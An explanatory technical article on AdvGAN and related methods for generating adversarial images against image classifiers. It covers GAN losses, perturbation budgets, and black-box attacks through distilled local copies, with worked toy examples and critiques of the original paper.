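# AdvGAN and the use of generator networks to create adversarial images

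## What is an adversarial image, and why train a network to make one?

An adversarial image is a picture altered slightly so that an image classifier mislabels it while a person still sees the original content. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced AdvGAN, which produces such images with a neural network. Most earlier methods compute a new alteration for each picture, using the internals of the classifier under attack. AdvGAN instead trains one network, the generator, to output the alteration directly, and another, the discriminator, to keep the altered pictures realistic. A 2019 successor, AdvGAN++, feeds the generator the classifier's internal features instead of the picture, and later versions vary the generator, the loss or the classifier layer used.

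Researchers make adversarial images to find out how fragile classifiers are and to train more robust ones. The second use, adversarial training, needs new images at every training step, so the amount of computation each image takes matters a good deal.

### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one per pixel (three per pixel in colour), usually scaled to between 0 and 1. The network turns the list into one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1 and serve as probabilities, and the class with the highest probability becomes the label.

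Training a network requires a measure of its error, called the loss. This is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. It is close to zero when the network is confident and right, and large when it is confident and wrong. The gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights shows how to adjust them to reduce the error. The same calculation also gives a gradient with respect to the pixels, which shows whether brightening each pixel would raise or lower the loss, and how quickly. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels in the direction that raises the loss.

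Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label. On handwritten digits, changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced their classifiers' accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, the full width of the brightness scale, made the digits hardly readable, but the classifiers still labeled about half of them correctly. The loss of accuracy therefore depends far more on the direction of the change than on its size.

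### Measuring the change and the success

The perturbation is the change added to the original image. Attackers usually accept a limit on its size, called the perturbation budget and written ε (epsilon). The most common limit uses the L-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is the perturbation's Euclidean length, or the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If all 784 pixels of a greyscale image change by 0.1, the L-infinity norm is 0.1 and the L2 norm is 2.8.

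Neither number measures what a person notices, and Carlini and Wagner (2016) concede in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that no such distance matches human perception perfectly. A high limit on pixel changes can also make the attack meaningless, because an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey square.

An attack is untargeted if any wrong label counts as a success, and targeted if the classifier must output one particular wrong label, which is harder to achieve. The attack success rate is the share of adversarial images that produce the intended error, though studies differ in which images they count.

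Three image collections recur in this literature:

- MNIST consists of handwritten digits in grey, 28 by 28 pixels, with 60,000 training images and ten classes. The usual budget is 0.3, which is large, but the images are nearly pure black and white and stay legible.
- CIFAR-10 consists of small colour photographs, also in ten classes. The usual budget is 8 on the 0-to-255 scale on which computers store pixel values.
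- The ImageNet-compatible set has 1,000 photographs of 299 by 299 pixels, each with its true label and a target label for targeted attacks. It takes its classes from ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, use it for their benchmark with a budget of 16 out of 255.

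### Attacking one image at a time

AdvGAN's usual competitors compute each perturbation separately. The cheapest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here x is the image, y its true label, L the loss and ∇ₓL the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so every pixel with a non-zero gradient increases or decreases by exactly ε. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the target label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

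In a toy example, an image has three pixels, (0.6, 0.5, 0.5), and a classifier computes the score s = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃. It outputs label A if s is positive and B if s is negative. The score here is 1.2 − 1.5 + 0.5 = 0.2, so the label is A, which we assume is correct. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then roughly (−0.90, 1.35, −0.45), with signs (−, +, −). Moving each pixel by ε = 0.1 in the direction of its sign gives the new image (0.5, 0.6, 0.4). Its score is 1.0 − 1.8 + 0.4 = −0.4, so the label changes to B. Brightening all three pixels by 0.1 would have left the score at 0.2.

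Goodfellow and colleagues note that the FGSM step is exact for a linear classifier like this one, so no other change within the budget does more harm. They also explain that large images are more vulnerable because the score shifts by ε times the average size of the weights times the number of pixels. In the toy example, that is 0.1 × 2 × 3 = 0.6. With 784 pixels and weights of the same average size, a change of under 0.0004 per pixel would shift the score just as far.

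Deep networks are not linear, and the gradient at the original image becomes a poorer guide as the pixels move away from it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient each time:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

The step size α is smaller than ε, and the projection Π moves any pixel that has left the permitted range back to its edge. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) start from a random point within the budget. They take 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST, and 7 or 20 steps of 2 (out of 255) on CIFAR-10. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was 56.1% accurate under FGSM and 45.8% accurate under 20-step PGD. They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. From this they conjecture that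 no other attack relying only on gradients will do much better. This is a large part of why PGD became a standard test of robustness.

The gap between one-step and multi-step attacks is wider when the network is undefended. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, FGSM succeeds on 49.2% of images against ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, while a ten-step version without the random start succeeds on 99.6%.

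Carlini and Wagner pose the problem the other way round. Their attack has no fixed budget. It looks for the smallest perturbation δ that yields the target label t, by minimising

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max(Z_other(x′) − Z_t(x′), −κ)

Z_t is the logit of the target class, and Z_other is the highest logit of any other class. When κ is zero, f reaches zero as soon as Z_t equals Z_other, and after that only the size of the perturbation matters. A larger κ means that Z_t must exceed Z_other by more. The constant c balances the two terms, and the attack uses binary search to find a good value for it. To keep pixels between 0 and 1, the attack optimises a new variable that it passes through the tanh function, whose output is bounded. It then rounds the result to pixel values that an image file can store.

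This is thorough but slow. In their comparison of loss functions, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c with 10,000 optimisation steps each, a total of 200,000 steps for each image and target. Most runs came close to their best answer within the first 1,000 steps, so an attacker could stop much earlier. The better loss functions succeeded on every MNIST image in that test.

### What the attacker can reach

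All these methods need the gradient of the target classifier, the model the attack is meant to fool, for every new image. This requires white-box access, meaning the attacker has the classifier's architecture and weights.

Xiao and colleagues coined the term "semi-white-box" for an attack that needs white-box access to the classifier only while the generator is being trained. Afterwards, the attacker can keep producing images without the classifier. The name can be slightly misleading, because the attacker has full access during training.

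In a black-box attack, the attacker never has access to the classifier's weights or gradients. Some attackers can query the classifier and see either its score for each class or only the final label. Others cannot query it, so they make adversarial images using a surrogate classifier that they control. They rely on transfer, meaning that images made to fool one classifier may also fool another.

Transfer happens often enough to be a threat, but an attack's success on the surrogate predicts it poorly. The ten-step attack succeeded 99.6% of the time on ResNet-50. When Wang and colleagues tested the same images on other networks, the success rate was 36.5% on VGG-16, another convolutional network, and 7.5% on a vision transformer, which has a quite different architecture. The cruder FGSM transferred better, with 54.6% on VGG-16 and 11.9% on the transformer. The extra steps seem to fit the perturbation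 to the peculiarities of one network.

### Paying once, in training

In a generator attack, the attacker trains a network on many images to output effective perturbations, rather than solving an optimisation problem for each image. Training takes a lot of computation, but each new perturbation then requires only one forward pass, a single run of the image through the generator, with no gradients.

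*Adversarial Transformation Networks* (Baluja and Fischer, 2017) introduced the first prominent system of this kind, about a year before AdvGAN. The idea came from artistic style transfer, where researchers had replaced a slow optimisation for each picture with a trained network. The new network takes an image and outputs an altered one, which goes into the target classifier. The first part of the training loss is the L2 distance between the altered image and the original, multiplied by a weight β. The second compares the classifier's probabilities for the altered image with an edited copy of its probabilities for the original, in which the target class moves to the top and all other classes keep their order. If the classifier ranks a handwritten 3 as "3, then 8, then 5" and the target is 7, the desired ranking is "7, then 3, then 8, then 5". Keeping the rest of the ranking intact discourages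 needless changes to the image. The error signal passes back through the frozen classifier and adjusts only the new network.

Each network targeted one label, so MNIST required ten networks. With the simplest of three designs, lowering β from 0.01 to 0.001 raised the average success rate from 69.1% to 95.9% but made the digits visibly less faithful to the originals. An attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much the images were distorted.

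The attacks transferred poorly to other classifiers. One set of networks had a success rate of 82.5% against the classifier used in training, but between 7.7% and 28.9% against four others. One of those four had the same architecture as the training classifier and differed only in its random initial weights, yet the success rate against it was 15.7%. Training against three classifiers at once raised the success rates against the two still unseen from 15.7% to 34.7% and from 28.9% to 64.1%.

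Baluja and Fischer also tried giving the network the activations of the classifier's second-to-last layer in addition to the image. At the middle setting of β, success rates changed by less than three percentage points, some up and some down. The true digit stayed in second place more often.

Baluja and Fischer compared two kinds of network on ImageNet. Networks that rebuilt the whole image succeeded more often but smoothed away fine detail. Networks that produced only a perturbation preserved the original better, but they added roughly the same pattern to every picture, in one case a ghostly piece of a football in the corner. A person would notice the pattern at once, and an L2 penalty does little to prevent it. Baluja and Fischer say that the image loss should ideally track human perception, and that they used L2 for simplicity.

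### A second network as the judge of realism

AdvGAN's answer was to borrow a learned measure of realism from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, had designed for creating new images from nothing. A GAN consists of two networks with opposed training goals. The generator G turns random noise z into an image. The discriminator D receives either a real image or a generated one and outputs the probability that it is real. In symbols:

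min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E stands for the average over many images or noise samples. Training the discriminator increases the expression by moving D towards 1 on real images and towards 0 on generated ones. Training the generator decreases it by changing the generated images so that D moves towards 1 on them. Training alternates between the two networks, usually with one update each. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police, with each side improving because the other does. Ideally, the generated images end up matching the real ones so well that D outputs one half for every image. In practice, a generator that trains too far ahead of its discriminator can collapse into producing the same few images.

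The shared word "adversarial" causes some confusion. In a GAN, it refers to the contest between two networks, which need not involve an attack on a classifier. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) warn in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* that "adversarial training" in the GAN sense is unrelated to the defence of the same name.

AdvGAN uses a generative adversarial network (GAN) to make adversarial images. Its generator takes a real image as input instead of noise and outputs a perturbation, which is added to the image. The discriminator tries to tell these altered images from untouched ones. A separate loss, computed from the target classifier's output, trains the generator to make the classifier assign the wrong label.

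## How does AdvGAN train its generator?

AdvGAN trains a generator G and a discriminator D together, and both start with random weights. The target classifier f is already trained, and its weights stay fixed.

### One training step

Suppose the attacker wants a classifier to label every handwritten digit as a 7. Xiao and colleagues train on batches of 128 images, and one image in the batch, x, is a 3. They state the objective rather than the order of the updates, but in ordinary GAN training one step would go like this:

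1. The generator receives x and outputs a perturbation, G(x), with one number per pixel. Adding the two gives the altered image, x + G(x).
2. The altered image goes to the discriminator, which outputs a single score for how real it looks. It also goes to the target classifier, which outputs a score for each digit.
3. The discriminator receives real images as well. An update to its weights raises its scores for real images and lowers its scores for altered ones. The generator does not change here.
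4. An update to the generator's weights lowers a combined loss. This loss is high if the classifier does not yet output 7, if the discriminator scores the altered image as fake, or if the perturbation is too large. The discriminator and the classifier do not change here.

Updating the generator requires a gradient for each of its weights, calculated backwards from the pixels of the altered image. The attack part of the loss depends on the classifier's output, so its gradient passes back through the classifier to reach those pixels. The gradient of the realism part passes back through the discriminator in the same way. The size part depends directly on G(x), so its gradient passes through neither network.

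Since x is fixed, a change of 0.01 in the generator's output is also a change of 0.01 in the altered image. The three pixel gradients therefore add up, and the sum passes back through the generator to its weights. Suppose the gradient of the attack part for one pixel is −0.5, so brightening the pixel would lower that part of the loss. If the realism part contributes +0.2 and the size part +0.1, the total is −0.2. The update still moves the generator towards brightening this pixel, but less strongly than the attack part alone would.

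PGD, the multi-step attack on single images, uses the same kind of pixel gradient to change the image itself, and the result is useful only for that image. AdvGAN uses the gradient to change the generator's weights, which are used for every image. An update that helps with one image of a 3 will often help with other 3s, including ones outside the training data.

Running the gradient backwards through the classifier requires its weights, which is why the attack is only semi-white-box.

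### The attack term

The combined loss is

L = L_adv + α · L_GAN + β · L_hinge

L_adv measures how far the classifier's prediction is from the wrong label the attacker wants, L_GAN measures realism, and L_hinge penalises large perturbations. The constants α and β set the weight of realism and perturbation size relative to the attack. Training updates the generator to minimise the total loss L and the discriminator to maximise it. Only L_GAN depends on the discriminator, so the discriminator trains as it would in an ordinary GAN.

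Xiao and colleagues don't include α, β or the size threshold in L_hinge in their list of training settings, so anyone who rebuilds AdvGAN has to find their own values. Karantonis (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks with AdvGAN and AdvRaLSGAN*, published code that lets the user set all three. The user can also choose how many updates the discriminator and the generator each get per batch, which matters if one network improves much faster than the other.

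In its general form, the attack term is the classifier's own training loss, usually cross-entropy, calculated as if the target label t were correct:

L_adv = E[ℓ_f(x + G(x), t)]

In the experiments, Xiao and colleagues replace cross-entropy with the margin loss from Carlini and Wagner's attack. Writing x′ for the altered image, this is

L_adv = max(max over i ≠ t of f(x′)ᵢ − f(x′)ₜ, κ), with κ = 0

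Here f(x′)ᵢ is the classifier's score for class i, which is a logit in Carlini and Wagner's version. Suppose the classifier gives the altered 3 a logit of 5.0 for "3", 4.1 for "8" and 2.0 for "7", with every other digit lower. The target is 7 and its highest-scoring rival is 3, so the loss is 5.0 − 2.0 = 3.0. While the loss is above zero, its gradient is +1 for the rival's logit, −1 for the target's logit and 0 for the others. The update therefore pushes the score for "3" down and the score for "7" up, and the score for "8" doesn't affect it unless 8 becomes the highest-scoring rival.

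After some updates, the logit for "7" is 5.5 and the highest other logit is 4.8. The difference is now −0.7, so the maximum with zero is 0. The gradient is also zero, so the attack term for this image no longer affects the generator's updates. If we count only these two classes, the probability of "7" is about 67% and the cross-entropy is still 0.40, so training with cross-entropy would continue to make the classifier more confident in the wrong answer.

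The margin loss thus lets the other two terms improve images that already fool the classifier. But these terms favour smaller changes, and if they shrink the perturbation too much, "7" no longer has the highest score and the attack term becomes active again. Successful images may therefore end up close to the point where the classifier changes its answer. They fool the classifier used in training, but may not fool one with slightly different boundaries. A larger κ in Carlini and Wagner's formula would guard against this.

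The sign of κ matters for anyone who wants a larger margin. Carlini and Wagner take the maximum with −κ, whereas Xiao and colleagues print κ. The two formulas are identical when κ = 0. With κ = 1, however, the printed loss would stop decreasing while the target class's score was still up to 1 point below the highest score among the other classes.

### The realism term

The GAN term has the same form as in an ordinary GAN, with the altered image in place of an image made from noise:

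L_GAN = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(x + G(x)))]

A generator that starts from noise has to learn how to draw a digit before its output looks real, but AdvGAN's generator receives a real digit and could output a perturbation of zero. The images would then be unchanged, so no discriminator could tell them from real ones, and the size term would also be zero. Only the attack term pushes the generator to change the image, while the realism term steers it towards changes that are hard to detect. If α is too high, the generator may change too little to fool the classifier.

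Xiao and colleagues specify that the discriminator's real images come from the original class. When the attack aims to make the classifier label a 3 as a 7, for example, the discriminator learns from real 3s. Otherwise the generator might lower both the attack loss and the realism loss by redrawing the 3 as a convincing 7. A person would also read that image as a 7, so it would not be adversarial.

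Xiao and colleagues do not explain how they apply this rule to batches that mix classes. The discriminator they describe receives an image without its label. If a batch mixes all ten digits, the discriminator can learn what real digits look like, but it has no information about which digit an altered image used to be. The rule would hold strictly if each batch contained only one original class, or if the discriminator also received the label.

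The discriminator receives one image at a time and scores whether it looks real. It never compares an altered image with its original, so an altered 3 would pass even if it looked like a 3 in somebody else's handwriting. The size term and the per-pixel limit keep the altered image close to the original.

For the actual training, Xiao and colleagues replace the logarithms with squared errors. They take this version from LSGAN, a GAN variant that Mao and colleagues proposed in 2016, because it had given better results and more stable training. In its usual form, the two networks minimise separate losses:

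Discriminator: ½ E[(D(x) − 1)²] + ½ E[D(x + G(x))²]

Generator: ½ E[(D(x + G(x)) − 1)²]

Each network's target scores are the same as in the logarithmic version. If an altered image scores 0.2, the generator's realism loss is ½ × 0.8² = 0.32.

The main advantage of the squared version appears when the discriminator can easily tell altered images from real ones. In the logarithmic version, the discriminator converts a raw score into a probability, and the gradient that reaches the raw score is only as large as that probability. If the discriminator gives an altered image a 1% chance of being real, the gradient has a size of 0.01, so the generator learns almost nothing from the kind of image it most needs to improve. The squared version uses the raw score directly, and at a score of 0.01 its gradient has a size of 0.99.

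### The size term

The last term is a hinge loss on the perturbation's L2 norm, its overall length:

L_hinge = E[max(0, ‖G(x)‖₂ − c)]

The attacker chooses the threshold c. If c is 4 and the perturbation has a norm of 5, the loss is 1, and the gradient shrinks all the changes in proportion. If the norm is 3.5, the loss is zero and the term has no effect. A plain L2 penalty, like the one in Baluja and Fischer's earlier networks, would keep shrinking the perturbation even when it was small enough.

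Xiao and colleagues add that the hinge loss can stabilise GAN training. They also tested the attack with parts of the loss removed, and the full loss gave the highest success rate on MNIST.

The hinge loss is a soft limit on the perturbation's length. A perturbation can be longer than c if the extra length lowers the other loss terms by more than it raises the weighted hinge term. Increasing the hinge term's weight, β, makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

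### An L2 loss and an L-infinity limit

In their tests, Xiao and colleagues limit the L-infinity norm of the perturbation rather than the L2 norm used in the hinge loss. Every attack they compare must stay within the usual L-infinity limits for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the limit for their ImageNet test is 0.01 on the 0-to-1 scale. The L2 hinge loss cannot enforce these limits.

If n pixel values all change by the full ε, the L2 norm is ε√n, and this is the highest norm that the per-pixel limit allows:

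| Images | Values per image (n) | Per-pixel limit (ε) | Highest possible L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 × 28 = 784 | 0.3 | 8.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 | 8/255 ≈ 0.031 | 1.74 |
| ImageNet-compatible set | 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 | 0.01 | 5.18 |

A perturbation can stay within the L2 limit and still exceed the per-pixel limit. On MNIST, a perturbation with an L2 norm of 8.4 could turn 70 black pixels completely white, which is enough to draw a new stroke. On CIFAR-10, turning one black pixel white changes three colour values by 1 each. The L2 norm is 1.73, just inside the 1.74 in the table, but each of those values has changed by about 32 times the per-pixel limit.

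An attacker could guarantee the MNIST limit of 0.3 per pixel by keeping the perturbation's L2 norm below 0.3, because no single pixel's change can be larger than the whole norm. But a perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.3 spread evenly over the image would change each pixel by only 0.011. An L2 threshold is therefore either too loose to guarantee the per-pixel limit or so strict that it rules out most of the perturbations the limit allows.

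The per-pixel limit needs its own mechanism, which Xiao and colleagues do not describe. Karantonis's code sets the largest change to a single pixel value separately from c. Its three default limits are the same as those in the original tests.

The simplest way to limit the perturbation is to clip it. If the limit is 0.3 and the generator outputs 0.45 for a pixel, the program replaces that value with 0.3. It then adds the perturbation to the image and clips the result to between 0 and 1 to keep it a valid image. At least one public reimplementation for MNIST clips at both points during training, and its developer found that training did not converge otherwise. Clipping only after training would also cause problems, because it would remove changes that the generator had learned to use to fool the classifier.

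Clipping also affects the gradients. When a pixel's output is 0.45, outside the clipping range, changing it to 0.44 or 0.46 doesn't change the altered image, so the attack and realism terms provide no gradient for that pixel. If the size term uses the output before clipping, it can still bring the value back into range.

Clipping every MNIST pixel change to within 0.3 also limits the norm of the clipped perturbation to 8.4. A hinge loss on that perturbation therefore has no effect unless its threshold c is below 8.4. With a lower c, the hinge pushes the generator towards perturbations that use less than the full budget.

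Xiao and colleagues report that the average perturbation was between 0.144 and 0.157 on their three MNIST classifiers, about half the limit. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.024 to 0.025, roughly 80% of the limit. If these figures are average absolute changes per pixel value, the perturbation's typical L2 norm was at least 4.0 on MNIST and 1.3 on CIFAR-10. Somebody rebuilding the system could use these norms as a rough guide for choosing c.

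### The networks and their settings

The generator's output must have the same dimensions as its input. Researchers had already built networks that do this for image-to-image translation, such as turning a sketch into a photograph. Xiao and colleagues take their generator from a 2016 design by Johnson and colleagues for artistic style transfer.

Convolutional layers first shrink the image while increasing the number of features stored at each position. A layer with a stride of 2 moves its filter two pixels at a time, which halves the width and height, so a 28-by-28 digit becomes 14 by 14. Several residual blocks then process this smaller version. Each block contains two convolutions and adds their result to its input, so it only has to learn a correction. The last layers enlarge the result to the original size. In the smaller version, each filter covers a larger part of the original image,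 which should help the network coordinate changes across a whole stroke.

Xiao and colleagues' notation can mislead anyone who copies the design, because it attaches a ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero, to the ordinary convolutions. If the final layer also had a ReLU, the generator could brighten pixels but never darken them. The MNIST reimplementation with clipping omits the ReLU from the final layer.

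The discriminator is much smaller. In the preprint's appendix, it has three convolutional layers with 8, 16 and 32 filters, followed by a layer that outputs a single number. In the preprint's main text, Xiao and colleagues instead describe it as similar to one of the target classifiers on MNIST and to a 32-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. In the published version, they say only that the generator and discriminator resemble the networks used for image-to-image translation.

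The optimiser is Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight according to that weight's recent gradients. The learning rate is 0.001 and the batch size is 128, so one pass through MNIST's 60,000 training images takes 469 steps.

### One generator for each target

The target label t appears in the loss, but the generator receives only the image. A generator trained with t = 7 therefore learns to make the classifier label every digit as a 7, and the attacker cannot change the target to 2 after training. Targeting all ten MNIST labels requires ten generators, as with Baluja and Fischer's networks. Some later versions avoid this by giving the generator the target label as a second input.

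The number of generators grows quickly because each one also depends on the classifier it trained against. Three MNIST classifiers with ten targets each would require 30 generators. If training includes clipping, each generator is also fitted to one perturbation limit. The MNIST reimplementation comes with 22 generators for a single classifier, with ten targeted and one untargeted at each of two limits.

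Training one generator per target class takes a lot of computation on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Xiao and colleagues tested 100 ImageNet photographs, choosing a random wrong class as the target for each. This would give about 95 different targets and so require about 95 generators. In describing the test, they do not say how many they trained.

An untargeted attack needs only one generator per classifier and limit, because any wrong label will do. Xiao and colleagues concentrate on targeted attacks but explain that the untargeted version maximises the distance between the classifier's prediction and the true label y. The attack term becomes the negative of the usual loss:

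L_adv = −E[ℓ_f(x + G(x), y)]

With cross-entropy, this term has no lower limit. It is −4.6 when the probability of the true label is 1%, and −9.2 when the probability is 0.01%. The generator can therefore keep lowering the total loss by reducing that probability further on images that already fool the classifier, even if the images become less realistic and the perturbations larger.

The margin loss has an untargeted form that avoids this problem:

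L_adv = max(f(x′)ᵧ − max over i ≠ y of f(x′)ᵢ, 0)

For the altered 3 with logits of 5.0 for "3", 4.1 for "8" and 2.0 for "7", this loss is 0.9, compared with 3.0 when the target is "7". The generator can push the image towards "8", the class with the next-highest logit, and the loss stays at zero once the logit for "8" exceeds the logit for "3".

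## How can AdvGAN attack a classifier it can only query?

Training AdvGAN's generator requires the target classifier's gradients, and an attacker who can only query the classifier does not have them. Xiao and colleagues therefore train a local copy, a second classifier that imitates the first, and run the usual attack on it. The imitation step is called distillation, after a 2015 method by Hinton and colleagues for training one network on another's outputs.

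Static distillation finishes the copy before the generator starts training. Dynamic distillation keeps correcting the copy while the generator trains.

### Static distillation

From here on, b is the black-box classifier under attack and f is the local copy. The attacker collects images from all classes, sends each one to b and records the output. The copy then trains to give the same outputs:

min over f: E[H(f(x), b(x))]

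H is the cross-entropy. If the outputs are probabilities, H = −Σ b(x)ᵢ log f(x)ᵢ, summed over the classes, and it is lowest when the copy's probabilities equal the target classifier's. This step uses only the recorded outputs of b, so it needs no gradient from b. Afterwards the copy's weights stay fixed, and the generator trains against it as it would against any classifier with known weights.

The copy learns from ordinary images, so it can agree with the original classifier on every one of them and still disagree on the slightly altered images used in the attack.

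In a toy example, an image has two pixels with brightnesses x₁ and x₂, which are equal in ordinary images. The target classifier computes the score 10x₁ + 10x₂ − 10, and the copy computes 20x₂ − 10. A positive score means label A and a negative score means label B. The two scores are identical for every ordinary image, so testing more ordinary images would never reveal the difference.

Suppose the attacker wants to change the label of the image (0.6, 0.6) from A to B and may change each pixel by up to 0.15. The copy's score doesn't depend on x₁, so the generator learns to darken only x₂. At (0.6, 0.45), the copy's score is −1, so it labels the image B. The target classifier's score is 6 + 4.5 − 10 = 0.5, so it still labels the image A. Darkening both pixels by 0.15 would have changed the target's label, but the copy gives no gradient for x₁.

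Training the generator makes this problem worse. Any change that flips the copy's label lowers the attack loss, whether it exploits a weakness that both classifiers share or a mistake that only the copy makes. The generator can therefore learn to produce images that fool the copy but not the original classifier.

A local copy's accuracy on ordinary images is a poor guide to the threat it poses. In *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025), as the number of queries rose from 10,000 to 200,000, the accuracy of a local copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier rose only from 84.2% to 87.8%, while the success rate of untargeted attacks made with it rose from 68.8% to 99.3%.

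### Dynamic distillation

Dynamic distillation also queries the target classifier on the generator's own images. Each round i has two steps.

1. The copy from the previous round, fᵢ₋₁, stays fixed. The generator and discriminator continue from their previous weights and train with the usual combined loss, using the copy in the attack term:

   Gᵢ, Dᵢ = arg min over G, max over D: L_adv(fᵢ₋₁) + α · L_GAN + β · L_hinge

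2. The generator stays fixed. The attacker sends its altered images to the target classifier, and the copy trains on those answers together with the answers for the original images:

   fᵢ = arg min over f: E[H(f(x), b(x))] + E[H(f(x + Gᵢ(x)), b(x + Gᵢ(x)))]

In the toy example, the attacker now sends (0.6, 0.45) to the target classifier. If we convert scores to probabilities with the logistic function, the target classifier gives label A a probability of 62% and the copy gives it 27%. The cross-entropy on this image is 0.94, and it would fall to 0.66 if the copy matched the target exactly.

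Retraining has to raise the copy's score at (0.6, 0.45) while keeping the sum of its two weights at 20, so that it still matches the target classifier on ordinary images. It can do both only by moving weight from x₂ to x₁. The match is exact when both weights are 10, as in the target. In the next round, the generator receives a gradient for both pixels and darkens both. At (0.45, 0.45) both classifiers have a score of −1, so the attack succeeds.

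A real network has far more weights, and one round will not correct them all. Each correction also changes what the generator learns next, which may expose new disagreements, so the two steps have to alternate.

The second objective includes adversarial images from only the current generator. The copy starts from its previous weights, but nothing else keeps it from forgetting what it learned from earlier generators' images. An attacker could keep those images and the classifier's outputs for them in the training set without making more queries.

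### Success rates in 2018

Xiao and colleagues tested both versions on five undefended classifiers, three for MNIST and two for CIFAR-10:

| Target classifier | Static distillation | Dynamic distillation |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, model A | 30.7% | 93.4% |
| MNIST, model B | 66.6% | 90.1% |
| MNIST, model C | 87.3% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 10.3% | 78.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 13.3% | 81.8% |

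The gain is largest on CIFAR-10, at about 68 percentage points for both classifiers. The static rates there may be close to zero in practice, because about 10% of CIFAR-10 images already belong to any given target class. If those images counted as successes, a generator that changed nothing would score about 10%.

The gain on model C is under 7 points, probably because the local copy used model C's architecture. A copy with the same layers as the target classifier may resemble it more closely, even on images unlike the training images. But a shared architecture does not guarantee this. Baluja and Fischer's attack transferred poorly even to a classifier with the same architecture, though neither classifier had trained on the other's outputs. Testing several architectures for the copy would show how much the match matters, but Xiao and colleagues report only one.

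"Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks" also assumes that the attacker knows nothing about the target classifier's training data and trains a copy of the classifier on separate images. Those images still seem to come from the same collections, MNIST and CIFAR-10. Someone attacking a commercial service may have nothing that resembles its training data so closely.

### Does the attack depend on transfer?

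Xiao and colleagues claim that AdvGAN can perform black-box attacks "without depending on transferability". I think this is too strong, at least if transfer has its usual meaning. In both versions, the generator learns only from the copy's gradients, and the target classifier's outputs affect it only by changing the copy's weights. The attack therefore still depends on transfer, because an image made to fool the copy must also fool a different network.

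Dynamic distillation makes transfer more likely by correcting the copy on the kind of image the generator produces. After training, the generator alters new images on which nobody has compared the two classifiers. The attack works on these images only if the corrections generalise to them.

Xiao and colleagues contrast their method with an earlier one that they say relies on transfer. In that method, from *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), the attacker also trains a local copy in rounds, adding synthetic images and the target classifier's labels for them. Starting from 100 MNIST images, the copy's labels matched the target classifier's on 78% of test images after nine rounds, or 89% with a better schedule for the step size. The two methods share the same principle and differ mainly in which synthetic images the attacker queries. AdvGAN has the advantage of using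 images from the generator that will carry out the attack.

Without transfer, an attack would have to use the target classifier to find out how to change the image. For example, the attacker could change one pixel value slightly, query the classifier and record how the score moves. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so estimating a single gradient this way takes 3,073 queries, including one for the unaltered image. An attacker with a local copy of the classifier can compute the gradient on that copy without querying the target.

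### Probabilities or labels

Xiao and colleagues describe b(x) as the black-box model's output, without saying whether it is a probability for each class or only the predicted label. Hinton's method normally uses probabilities, so Xiao and colleagues probably used them too.

The formula also works if the service returns only a label, such as "3". In that case b(x) is 1 for that class and 0 for every other, and the copy trains like an ordinary classifier, with the service's answers as its labels. Each answer then contains much less information. In the toy example, the label A at (0.6, 0.45) shows that the copy's score there should be positive, but not that it should be 0.5. Any weight on x₁ above about 6.7 would satisfy this. A copy with weights of 20 and 0 would be as wrong as before, but about the other pixel, and the attacker would need another round to find out.

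*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that some commercial systems deliberately withhold their confidence scores. If the 2018 success rates were obtained using probabilities, they are little evidence of how well AdvGAN would do against such a system.

### How many queries does it take?

Xiao and colleagues don't report how many queries the attack used. This is a serious gap because a real service may charge for each query, limit how many a user can make, or detect an unusual number of them.

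The formulas show that the number of queries grows with each round, because the altered images change and must be queried again. The attacker needs to query each original image only once. As an illustration, 10,000 images and ten rounds would take 10,000 queries for the originals and 100,000 for the altered images, or 110,000 in total. Separate runs for ten target labels would take about a million queries, although one copy of the classifier could perhaps serve several generators.

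The number of queries grows faster in the 2016 method, almost exponentially with the number of rounds according to *Query-Efficient Black-Box Attack by Active Learning* (2018). The 2016 work reduced it by querying only a random sample of the synthetic images, but this also somewhat lowered agreement with the target classifier.

A trained AdvGAN generator needs no further queries, so a fair comparison divides the training queries among all the images attacked. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019) recommended this calculation for a similar attack, where 2,000 training queries over 1,000 images add two queries per image. The illustrative 110,000 queries would average 110 per image over 1,000 images, but only 1.1 over 100,000. *DST* (2022), a later method for training local copies, makes such comparisons possible by reporting training and attack queries separately.

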